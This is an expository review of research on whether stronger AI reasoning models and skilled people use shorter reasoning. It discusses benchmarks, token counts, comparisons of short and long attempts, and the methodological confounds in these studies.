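Users can switch the long reasoning, or "thinking", of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on and off. Researchers can therefore compare a model with itself, which leaves much less doubt about what else differs than comparing two different models. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters both ways. On simple queries such as 7+2, the models took five to twenty times as long with thinking on.

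Long reasoning improved accuracy on simple reasoning problems most for models below roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the gain was mostly close to zero. This is some of the better evidence that weaker reasoners need more written steps, because the small models needed long reasoning for problems that the large ones could solve without it. The test is still coarse, because it compares only two ways of answering and doesn't find the length at which each model does best.

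The gain did not vanish for large models on every school problem. The largest Qwen3 model produced these results on word problems of increasing difficulty:

| Problems | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Grade 3 | 89.0% | 96.8% | 60 | 430 |
| Grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |

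By grade 5, even a model of 235 billion parameters gained 14 points from thinking. It is uncertain how much of that gain required long reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, got 92.6% on GSM8K with about 220 tokens. The two studies ran their tests differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Qwen3's answers with thinking off were unusually poor. A few more lines of working might have closed much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the extra computation on GSM8K produced no measurable gain.

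To see what the extra text contained, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, divide the reasoning of four large models into parts and label how each part related to earlier ones. Two patterns dominated. In the Explorer pattern, a model may find the right answer early but keeps trying alternatives. In the Late Landing pattern, the reasoning converges on a single answer near the end. They conclude that excessive checking and exploration are the main causes of overthinking.

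### Habit or need

Models that are stronger at hard mathematics wrote far more on trivial sums than weaker ones did. This is direct evidence against the claim that a stronger reasoner takes a shorter path on the same problem. It applies even though all the models can add 2 and 3, because people who make this claim usually mean strong reasoners in general, and they would expect a good mathematician to answer 2+3 at once.

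The evidence is much weaker against the claim about optimal length. DeepSeek-R1 may write hundreds of tokens about an easy problem without needing them, so a common reply is that long answers to easy questions are a habit from training. A model trained on hard problems, where rechecking often helps, may keep rechecking when there are no errors to find.

There is good evidence that reasoning models write more than they need to. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview further on streamlined versions of its own answers. It then used 48.6% fewer tokens on competition problems with no loss of accuracy, so much of the original text was unnecessary even on those problems. Srivastava and colleagues told reasoning models to answer in as few tokens as possible. The models cut their output by 38–63% and lost between 1.4 and 3.9 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the cut text did little for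 accuracy, but some of it helped. Even with this instruction, Phi-4-reasoning used 5.9 times as many tokens as Phi-4.

When responses were cut off at 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell from 72% to 53% and Qwen3-14B's from 87% to 35%. Many responses probably ran out of space before the model wrote its answer, since the share of Qwen3-14B's responses that gave an answer in the required format also fell, from 99% to 50%. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models need long solutions. Cutting off a long solution is a poor test of how well a model would do if it had learned to write a short one.

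What to expect of better models depends on where the habit comes from. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) raises three possible causes: a flaw in a particular reinforcement learning method, patterns in the training data, and a structural property of the way developers train reasoning models. Developers could fix the first two without losing the gains from reasoning training. If the third is right, the training that makes models better at hard problems would tend to keep making them wordy on easy ones.

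Measurements from 2026 show that models still keep reasoning well past their answers. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on a final answer. The strongest of the five did no better than the rest, with a share of over half. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports shares of 41–74% for six open models, using a different method to locate where overthinking begins. Both papers use benchmark problems rather than trivial sums, and the models they name date from 2025. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says that reasoning models write tens or even hundreds of times more than other models on trivial problems, but it cites Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper for this, so it adds no evidence that the newest models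 would still solve 2+3 thirteen times.

For those models, the answer may depend as much on a setting as on the model. According to *Exstill* (2026), GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on the request's complexity. OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from none to maximum, while the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use maximum effort by default. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort level from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. A short answer to an easy sum may therefore only mean that the request went to a fast model or that the user chose a low effort level.

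## Comparing stronger and weaker models on the same problems

### Larger and smaller models in one family

Wu and colleagues looked for the number of reasoning steps that made each of four Qwen2.5 models most accurate. The models have 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to follow instructions but not to write long chains of thought. The smallest model was most accurate with 14 steps and the largest with 4.

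The questions came from level 5, the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each model, the researchers drew 30 questions at random and sampled 60 solutions to each question. To vary the length of the solutions, they used three sets of eight worked examples and sampled 20 solutions with each set. They then grouped the solutions by length into five-line bins and looked for the bin with the highest average accuracy.

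This is the most direct test on released models of the claim about optimal length, because it varies the length for each model instead of only recording its default length. But 30 questions is a small sample. If a model almost always solves half of them and almost never solves the rest, the standard error of its accuracy is about nine points, however many solutions the researchers sample per question. The two optima are also only ten lines, or two bins, apart. Wu and colleagues found the same trend on science and technology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

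A bigger problem is that each bin contains a different mix of questions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this as a source of noise, but it could also bias the result. Suppose a large model solves easy questions in about 4 lines and hard ones in about 14, and the number of lines has no effect on its accuracy on either. Its accuracy would still peak at 4 lines, because that bin holds the easy questions. A small model that uses 14 lines on the same easy questions would peak at 14. The experiment would then be measuring how many lines each model writes on easy questions. Finding the best length for each question separately would remove this bias, and Wu and colleagues did that when they studied the effect of difficulty.

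The same bias may explain why the longest solutions were so inaccurate. For the 72-billion-parameter model, they were up to 40 points less accurate than solutions of the best length. The theory predicts that long solutions reduce accuracy more for strong models than for weak ones, and the gap did grow with model size. But many of the longest solutions were probably for the hardest questions.

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, compared reasoning models without fixing the length of their responses. Their benchmark has 200 problems: 100 in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science. To select them, they ran a varied set of models on a larger pool, kept the problems with an average accuracy between 10% and 90%, and picked the ones on which the models' token counts varied most. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5, with token counts that include both the reasoning and the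 answer.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Tokens, all problems | Tokens, programming | Tokens, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 21.5% | 116,222 | 48,894 | 200,282 |
| 35 billion | 46.0% | 43,364 | 13,769 | 72,916 |
| 122 billion | 53.5% | 23,554 | 13,874 | 33,166 |
| 397 billion | 67.5% | 26,178 | 19,404 | 35,771 |

The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was three times as accurate as the smallest and wrote less than a quarter as much. It probably also used less total computation, since only 17 billion of its parameters are used for each token. But the whole drop in length came between the smallest model and the 122-billion-parameter one. The largest model was 14 points more accurate than the 122-billion-parameter model and wrote about 11% more. On the programming problems, it wrote about 40% more than either of the two middle models.

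The way Du and colleagues chose the problems also exaggerates the differences. A problem was more likely to enter the benchmark if some models wandered on it while others went straight to an answer, so the differences are probably smaller on ordinary problems.

Most of the smallest model's tokens must have gone into wrong answers, because it got 78.5% of the problems wrong. The averages in the table would result if both it and the largest model used 20,000 tokens on each correct answer, while the smallest used about 143,000 on each wrong answer and the largest about 39,000. The published totals are therefore compatible with both models using the same number of tokens on the problems they solved. This could also explain why output length hardly changed with model size on the basic arithmetic in the previous section. Even small models can finish many of those sums, so they have fewer chances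 to produce long failed attempts.

Other model families give mixed results on the same benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53.5% to 43.5%, and used fewer tokens, about 21,000 to 36,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, 84.5% to 58.5%, but used more tokens, about 28,600 to 16,200. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-Pro was also more accurate than MiMo-v2.5 and used more tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each used just under 1,100 tokens, although Opus was 15 points more accurate.

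Du and colleagues conclude that "smarter and larger models generally produce shorter responses". Their results support this for Qwen3.5 and Gemini 2.5 but give little support for a general rule. Their combined score, which subtracts a penalty for tokens from accuracy, can't settle the question either, because they set the size of the penalty partly so that stronger models would rank above weaker ones.

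### Newer and older models

*The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) compared two generations of OpenAI's small reasoning models on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The older model, o1-mini, got between 40% and 60% right in each area of mathematics. The newer o3-mini, at medium effort, did better, with at least 50% right in every area. Yet the token counts of their correct answers had almost identical distributions.

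The stronger model thus did not need longer reasoning, but this comparison does not show that its reasoning was shorter. It may have been shorter on the problems that both models solved. Harder problems usually take more tokens, and o3-mini probably solved more of them. If so, it must have used fewer tokens on other problems to end up with the same distribution. Ballon and colleagues describe the result as thinking harder, not longer. OpenAI does not publish the size of either model, so o3-mini could also be doing more computation per token.

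At high effort, o3-mini gained only about 4% over medium and used at least twice as many tokens. It used more tokens on every kind of problem, including those it could already solve at medium effort, and more than 50,000 on some. Whether o3-mini reasons at greater length than o1-mini therefore depends on the effort setting.

Developers' claims about speed also don't establish how long a model's reasoning is. OpenAI said that o3-mini at medium effort matched its larger model o1 in mathematics, coding and science while responding faster. The faster responses may not have been shorter, because a smaller model usually produces each token more quickly. To support a claim about reasoning length, a developer would need to report token counts and effort settings for both models.

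In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025), o3-mini solved the largest share of problems, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, and used fewer tokens than R1 at every problem size. For both models, token use grew roughly in proportion to problem size, and at a similar rate. If R1 wrote more because it had to take smaller steps, its token count should have grown faster than o3-mini's. A roughly constant surplus looks more like a habit, such as restating the problem or checking the answer once more at the end.

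Du and colleagues' benchmark includes models released up to spring 2026. The table shows seven cases where it includes two successive versions of a model.

| Older and newer version | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 53.5%, 76.0% | 20,979, 3,263 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, M2.7 | 44.5%, 69.0% | 57,346, 44,031 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 | 84.5%, 83.0% | 28,582, 7,481 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 82.0%, 86.0% | 3,177, 4,692 |
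| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 72.5%, 75.0% | 34,510, 42,243 |
| GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | 59.5%, 63.5% | 45,210, 59,641 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B | 46.0%, 47.5% | 43,364, 57,655 |

Three of the newer versions wrote less and four wrote more. The two largest gains in accuracy, for Gemini and MiniMax, came with shorter answers, which fits the claim, but the four smaller gains came with longer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 cut its output to about a quarter but lost 1.5 points, or three problems out of 200, so it isn't an example of a more accurate model writing less. It is unclear from the figures whether Anthropic trained the model to reason more briefly or only changed how much it reasons by default.

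Over a longer period, the outputs of reasoning models have been growing about fivefold a year, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Du and colleagues cite. Models also became much more capable over those years, so greater capability has generally come with longer reasoning so far, although some models reasoned more briefly than their predecessors.

### Stronger models with longer optimal lengths

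The clearest evidence against the claim about optimal length comes from comparing models trained in different ways. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) tested six reasoning models and nine instruction-tuned models on ten kinds of task. For each model and task, they looked for the optimal length in tokens, which they call the critical length.

They chose tasks solvable by a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. To decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, for example, it needs two states, "even" and "odd", and reads one bit per move. The researchers could set both the number of states and the number of moves, so they could compare long and short answers to problems of the same difficulty, which Wu and colleagues' test on competition mathematics did not allow.

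The reasoning models had longer critical lengths than the instruction-tuned ones. The best-matched pair is DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size built on the same base model. The table gives their accuracy on four of the tasks, and the shortest and longest critical length across the versions of each task.

| Task | V3 accuracy | V3 critical length | R1 accuracy | R1 critical length |
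|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a position in a list | 99.9% | 99–549 | 98.6% | 258–1,683 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 90.5% | 97–823 | 99.2% | 316–2,453 |
| Following swaps of objects | 89.9% | 164–355 | 98.4% | 415–1,325 |
| Deducing an order | 85.7% | 338–2,315 | 98.9% | 535–957 |

R1 was about nine points more accurate than V3 in arithmetic and in following swaps, and it did best with roughly three times as many tokens. Its shortest critical length was longer than V3's on all eight tasks for which the study gives figures for both models. On the position task, R1 had the longer critical length but was no more accurate, so the extra text there didn't reflect greater capability.

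The method may account for part of this. Lee and colleagues gave no instructions about length and grouped the answers by how long they turned out to be, so a peak can appear only at a length the model produces. R1 rarely answers in a hundred tokens, so the experiment can't show how well R1 would do if it had learned to answer that briefly.

A second pair of models from the same study gives some support to the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek trained two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text written by R1. On all five tasks with figures for both, the larger model had the lower minimum critical length. In deducing an order, for example, the minimum was 503 tokens for the larger model and 839 for the smaller. The maximum was lower for the larger model on two of the tasks and higher on three, perhaps because it could also solve harder versions that need more text. So training a model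 to reason seems to lengthen its best reasoning, but making it larger, with similar training, may shorten it, at least on easier problems.

Two tests of reasoning about images add to the evidence that stronger models write more, though they record only the lengths that models choose. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) compared ten models and found that those with longer outputs tended to score higher. *MMR-Life* (2026) reports that each doubling of output length went with a roughly similar gain in score. Both mix reasoning models with ordinary ones, so the trend may again mostly reflect the difference in training. In MMR-Life, longer reasoning helped with analogies but not with inductive problems, in which a model must infer a general rule from examples.

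In the theory-of-mind result mentioned at the start, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter one with 2,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit doesn't measure how long the models reasoned. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* cut off reasoning that reached the limit, inserted the marker that ends it, and made the model answer, but a model could also stop earlier. The best limit is the one at which the gain from cutting off hopeless attempts most exceeds the loss from cutting off promising ones.

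The test's general settings also allowed at most 2,048 tokens per response. If that cap applied here, 2,000 was close to the highest limit the researchers could try, and the larger model's best limit might be higher. The cap may also explain why unlimited reasoning did so badly. On the same test, DeepSeek-R1's incorrect responses cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of them may have been cut off before giving an answer.

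The same experiment shows how much a poor choice of length can distort a comparison between models. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, the smaller model scored 70.6%, up from 48.1% without one. The larger model scored 68.0% without a limit. Someone who compared only the smaller model with the limit and the larger model without it would conclude that the smaller model was the better reasoner.

### What distorts the comparisons

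Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, have a small effect on token counts. Du and colleagues ran several widely used tokenizers over the complete output of one model, and the totals differed by at most 10%. Tokenizers could therefore account for a gap of up to 10% between two models from different developers, but not for one model writing four times as much as another.

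Hidden reasoning is harder to correct for. Several developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it, and report the number of tokens for billing. Outsiders can then compare totals but can't count steps or measure directness. They also have to trust the totals, and some that Du and colleagues report look wrong. GPT-5.4 averages 4,646 tokens on the mathematics problems at low effort but only 659 at high effort, with about the same accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash averages 1,615 tokens on the leaderboard, but in another analysis in the same paper it reaches a limit of about 64,000 tokens on roughly a quarter of the problems. Those problems alone would bring the average to about 16,000, so the two results can't describe the same setting.

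Effort settings can change the length of a model's responses more than a new generation does. GPT-5.5 got 26% right with 260 tokens when its reasoning was off, 75% with 1,603 at low effort, 86% with 4,692 at medium and 90% with 13,271 at the highest setting. It is therefore more informative to compare how many tokens each model needs to reach the same accuracy than to compare one setting of each. GPT-5.4 reached 78% with 3,056 tokens at low effort and 82% with 3,177 at medium. Interpolating linearly between its low and medium settings, GPT-5.5 would need about 2,400 tokens for 78% and about 3,600 for 82%. The newer model would use fewer tokens at 78% and more at 82%, but with 200 problems the difference could easily be chance.

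Commercial pressure may also influence how long models reason. On this benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 at medium effort (82.5% and 82.0%) but used 26 times as many tokens. Du and colleagues find that open models, which anyone can download and run, are generally much wordier than closed models of similar accuracy. A company that runs its own model for millions of subscribers saves money on every token it cuts, while one that gives its model away leaves most of that cost to others and may care more about topping the accuracy rankings. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the difference in effort settings surely accounts for some of the gap between these two models.

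Developers can shorten a model's reasoning without changing its capability much. When Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length, its average length on the mathematics problems fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, and its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%. If the developer of a strong model applies such a penalty and the developer of a weak one doesn't, the strong model will look more concise for reasons unrelated to its capability.

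Even with perfect token counts, the result can depend on which problems are averaged. In an invented example, a weak and a strong model both solve five easy problems using 1,000 tokens per problem. On five hard problems, the strong model succeeds using 9,000 tokens per problem, while the weak one fails after using 30,000.

| Average over | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 15,500 | 5,000 |
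| Each model's correct answers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Problems that both solved | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Depending on the comparison, the stronger model appears to write a third as much as the weaker one, five times as much, or the same amount. Du and colleagues average over all problems, which favours the finding that stronger models write less. Ballon and colleagues compare correct answers, which favours the opposite finding, so even the fact that o3-mini wrote about as much as o1-mini is some evidence that stronger models write less.

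### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use models that differ in size but share the same training data and method, including any penalty on length. The models would need to be open so that researchers could count steps as well as tokens. The two Llama models trained on R1's text nearly meet these conditions, but Lee and colleagues recorded only the lengths they happened to produce.

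The researchers would also have to make each model reason at many lengths. Worked examples, as in Wu and colleagues' test, are better than cutting the text off because they let the model finish its solution. But examples may not shorten a reasoning model's answers much if it strongly tends to write long ones. Training copies of each model on solutions of different lengths would be more reliable, but much more expensive.

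Finally, the test would need to give every model the same hundreds of problems, with many attempts at each problem and length. The researchers could then find the best length for each model on each problem, and compare only the problems that both models solve some of the time. The claim about optimal length would gain support if the larger model's accuracy peaked at fewer steps on most of these problems. If both models peaked at the same length and the larger one was more accurate there, greater capability would have improved the steps without reducing their number.

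## Short and long attempts by the same model

Two models usually differ in more than capability, so researchers also compare a model with itself. A language model picks each token partly at random, so it writes a different chain of thought each time it answers the same question. Researchers can sample twenty answers to each question, score the shortest and the longest, and compare the average scores of the two groups across all questions. Both groups come from the same model and the same questions, so neither the choice of model nor the difficulty of the questions can explain a gap between the averages.

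### Twenty attempts at each question

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues) compares short and long attempts by each of four open reasoning models. Each model made twenty attempts at each of 90 problems from three mathematics competitions and 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The table shows accuracy and average reasoning length on the mathematics problems.

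| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4%, 7,083 tokens | 47.7%, 12,270 tokens | 28.9%, 19,098 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0%, 5,791 tokens | 55.5%, 11,218 tokens | 37.8%, 19,233 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1%, 10,109 tokens | 68.9%, 14,685 tokens | 56.7%, 21,867 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 83.3%, 12,750 tokens | 78.2%, 18,954 tokens | 58.9%, 24,615 tokens |

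The longest attempts did worst for every model on every benchmark. The gap between the shortest and longest attempts reached 34.5 percentage points, for Nemotron. On the science questions it was smaller, between 8 and 13 points.

Whether the shortest attempts are better than random ones is less certain. For every model, the gap between the shortest and longest attempts comes more from the longest doing worse than a random attempt than from the shortest doing better, and the two contributions are close only for Nemotron. DeepSeek-R1's longest attempts were 19 points less accurate than a random attempt, while its shortest were only 5 points more accurate. On one of the competitions, QwQ-32B's shortest attempts were less accurate than random ones. Its shortest attempts were two points more accurate overall, but with one attempt at each of 90 problems, the standard error is up to about five points,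 so this gain could easily be due to chance.

Hassid and colleagues left out attempts in which the model was still reasoning after 32,768 tokens, because these often get stuck in endless loops. Unfinished attempts are both very long and wrong, so including them would have widened the accuracy gap between short and long attempts without revealing anything about finished reasoning.

A user can apply this finding by starting several attempts at once, stopping the rest when the first three finish, and taking a vote among those three. On the mathematics problems, this did better than a vote among all the attempts for every model and at every level of computation tested. Taking only the first attempt to finish used even less computation, but for three of the four models it did worse than the full vote once there were enough attempts.

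### When long answers go with hard questions

When a comparison mixes easy and hard questions, wrong answers can be longer on average even if length does no harm. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, using 1,000 tokens on each and getting 90% right. It also answers 100 hard ones, using 10,000 tokens on each and getting 30% right. Length has no effect on accuracy within either group, yet the model's right answers average 3,250 tokens and its wrong ones 8,875.

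Repeated attempts at each question would reveal the mistake. If the lengths varied a little between attempts, the shortest and longest attempts would each be right 90% of the time on the easy questions and 30% of the time on the hard ones. Averaged over all the questions, the shortest and longest attempts would each score 60%.

This problem affects many published comparisons. For example, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks and reports that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. That could be simply because those questions are harder.

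It also affects a study of answer length on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues had four reasoning models each answer 150 problems three times. They sorted each model's 450 answers by length into ten equal groups and calculated each group's accuracy.

| Model | Shortest group | Best group | Ninth group | Longest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
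| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% (third and fourth) | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% (third) | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% (fourth) | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% (second) | 68.9% | 84.4% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long answer from DeepSeek-R1 or its smaller relative is a sign that the model is struggling. It is a much weaker sign for QwQ and Qwen3, because they routinely write long answers. Qwen3's accuracy falls by 31 points between the second group and the ninth and recovers only in the last, although the researchers describe it as essentially flat. Each group has just 45 answers, so some of these swings are noise.

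Differences between problems probably explain much of the pattern. DeepSeek-R1's longest group averaged 32 times as many words as its shortest. But when the model solved the same problem three times, its shortest solution was only about 16% shorter than one picked at random, so most of the spread in length between the groups seems to come from the problems.

The limit on response length may also exaggerate the contrast between models. The researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens. The longest groups of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 4,525 and 4,727 words, which may be close to the cap for text full of mathematical symbols. Some of these responses may therefore have been cut off before the model gave an answer. Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, more than 8,192 tokens can normally hold, so the cap apparently didn't limit its reasoning. If so, DeepSeek-R1's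 accuracy may have fallen sharply partly because the cap cut off its responses but not Qwen3's.

A model's reasoning can be longer on harder questions, and also longer when it gets a given question wrong. When Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into thirds by each model's success rate, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13,000 tokens on the easiest third and 28,400 on the hardest. In the middle third, its right answers averaged 15,300 tokens and its wrong ones 20,900. On the hardest third of the science questions, however, its right and wrong answers both averaged 17,900 tokens, and the other three models' right answers were slightly longer than their wrong ones.

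### What long attempts contain

Even on a single question, length may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. A solver who starts with a bad idea may write several pages, give up, try something else and still get the answer wrong. Stopping that solver early would save time but wouldn't produce the right answer.

To find a better predictor of failure than length, Feng and colleagues collected 16 attempts at each of about 500 mathematics and science questions from ten models. For each attempt, they measured how far its length and other features differed from the average for that question. For most models, shorter attempts were more often right, especially on harder mathematics problems. On easy problems the relationship was weaker, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer reasoning.

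The failed-step fraction, the share of steps in abandoned branches, predicted accuracy more consistently. A higher fraction went with lower accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. The amount of checking was a less reliable predictor, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more often right on mathematics when it checked more. How early the first abandoned step came made almost no difference.

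Feng and colleagues then used these measures to choose one of 64 attempts at each problem in AIME 2025, one of the mathematics competitions. Choosing the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Choosing the shortest attempt usually helped too, but less, and it didn't help for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The test shows only that abandoned steps predict failure, because choosing between finished attempts doesn't change what is in them, though the researchers call the result causal evidence.

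Hassid and colleagues found a similar pattern with a cruder measure, a count of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of them in right answers to mathematics problems and 352 in wrong ones. Longer text contains more of these words, so they also compared attempts of similar length. Right answers still had fewer in almost every case, although DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on mathematics.

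Berdoz and colleagues' work on logic puzzles separates directness from length more clearly, because its measure of efficient flow is nearly unrelated to token count (r = −0.05). Longer attempts tended to have more checking claims relative to claims that supported the solution (r = 0.53). Efficient flow correlated with more accurate claims (r = 0.37), and failed attempts at one type of puzzle were less than half as efficient as successful ones. These correlations combine several models and puzzle sizes, so they don't compare attempts at the same puzzle.

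### Does removing failed work help?

To test whether abandoned branches cause errors, Feng and colleagues edited 80 failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b. They cut each attempt off at the end of an abandoned branch and had the model generate eight continuations from that point. They repeated the test with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

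| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. For DeepSeek-R1, replacing it with a summary worked almost as well. This suggests that a long failed argument in the text does more harm than a brief note that the idea failed. Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully recover from mistakes when they backtrack.

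The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers edited only failed attempts. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success before a detour, and that half of all detours raise the chance to 70% while the other half lower it to 30%. Detours then do no harm on average, but the bad ones account for 70% of the failed attempts. Among failed attempts, the chance of success after the detour averages 42%, so deleting the detour would appear to raise it by eight points, to 50%. Editing attempts chosen without regard to their outcome would remove this bias.

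### Making an attempt longer or shorter

Researchers have also changed the length of reasoning directly, for example by adding the word "wait" so that the model keeps reasoning. Feng and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy first rose as researchers kept adding the word, and then fell. Forcing a model to continue can therefore lower its accuracy after some point, although the text it is forced to write may be worse than text it would have written anyway.

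Training on shorter reasoning had only a small effect. Hassid and colleagues had QwQ-32B answer 1,000 questions ten times each, then trained one copy of an ordinary Qwen model on the shortest answer to each question and another on the longest. On the mathematics problems, the copy trained on short answers got 57.9% right with 16,706 tokens, and the copy trained on long answers got 56.0% right with 18,094. This difference in accuracy is much smaller than the gaps between the shortest and longest attempts, but the two copies' reasoning also differed in length by only about 8%.

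*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a longer answer can be better or worse depending on how it begins. The researchers gave Olmo-3-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length, the first few characters of its answer and let it write the rest. When the answer began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, and the average length rose from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700.

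Some other openings led to answers about twice as long again, but these were less accurate than answers with no fixed opening, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain from "Okay". When the researchers counted only the answers that the model reached within a given number of tokens, the "Okay" opening was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

The opening seems to work by prompting a particular kind of text. In part of Olmo's training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". When Wang and colleagues replaced that word with "chicken" and repeated a shortened version of this training, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. In the original model, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph raised accuracy to about 70%, but inserting it at later paragraphs made accuracy lower than with no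 insertion. The effect may be smaller for reasoning models because they already tend strongly to begin in particular ways.

### Why this doesn't rank models

For many models, a shorter attempt at a question is more often right than a longer one, at least when the question is neither very easy nor close to the limit of what the model can do. This supports the claim about attempts by a single reasoner, but it doesn't show that stronger reasoners write less than weaker ones or have shorter optimal lengths.

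In Hassid and colleagues' figures, each model's shortest attempts were more accurate than its longest, yet the most accurate model also wrote the most. DeepSeek-R1's shortest attempts averaged 12,750 tokens, slightly more than a random attempt by Nemotron, and were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Nemotron. Choosing the shorter of two attempts by the same model would therefore often select the better one, but ranking these two models by brevity would put the weaker one first.

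## How practice shortens reasoning in people and models

Practice makes a person better at one kind of problem and changes little else about them. Comparing someone before and after practice therefore avoids many of the difficulties of comparing two people or two models. Practised people are almost always faster, but their reasoning is not necessarily shorter.

Suppose a beginner solves an equation in four steps of two seconds each, and after a month of practice she takes four seconds instead of eight. We can't tell from the total time alone whether she is doing the same four steps twice as fast, has merged them into two steps of two seconds each, or is remembering part of the answer because she has seen this exact equation before.

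### Merging small steps

Psychologists often describe a skill as a set of rules for what to do in particular situations. To solve x + A = B, a beginner might use one rule to subtract A from both sides, which gives x + A − A = B − A, and another to cancel the two As, which gives x = B − A. After using the two rules together many times, the beginner can form a single rule that goes straight from x + A = B to x = B − A. In Wu and colleagues' formula, this raises M, the largest step the reasoner can manage, but only for equations of this kind.

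In *How People Learn to Skip Steps*, Blessing and Anderson (1996) studied step skipping with an artificial version of algebra called Symbol Fun. Participants see a string of unfamiliar symbols, some of which stand for numbers and some for operations, and have to get one particular symbol alone on the left (Blessing, 1996, *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples*). Because nobody has seen the task before, the researchers can control what participants know when they start. The rules are similar to those of algebra but not identical. One problem, translated into ordinary symbols, goes from −x + A = B to −x = B − A and then to x = B + A, whereas school algebra would give x = A − B.

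Blessing and Anderson had participants think aloud, and used the recordings to distinguish two kinds of step skipping. A solver may stop writing a step but still perform it mentally, which they call overt skipping. With more practice, the solver may stop performing the step at all. They call this covert skipping, and it is the only kind that saves mental work. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite the same study as showing that people stopped mentioning the worked examples they had started from as they learned, which suggests that they had formed their own rules.

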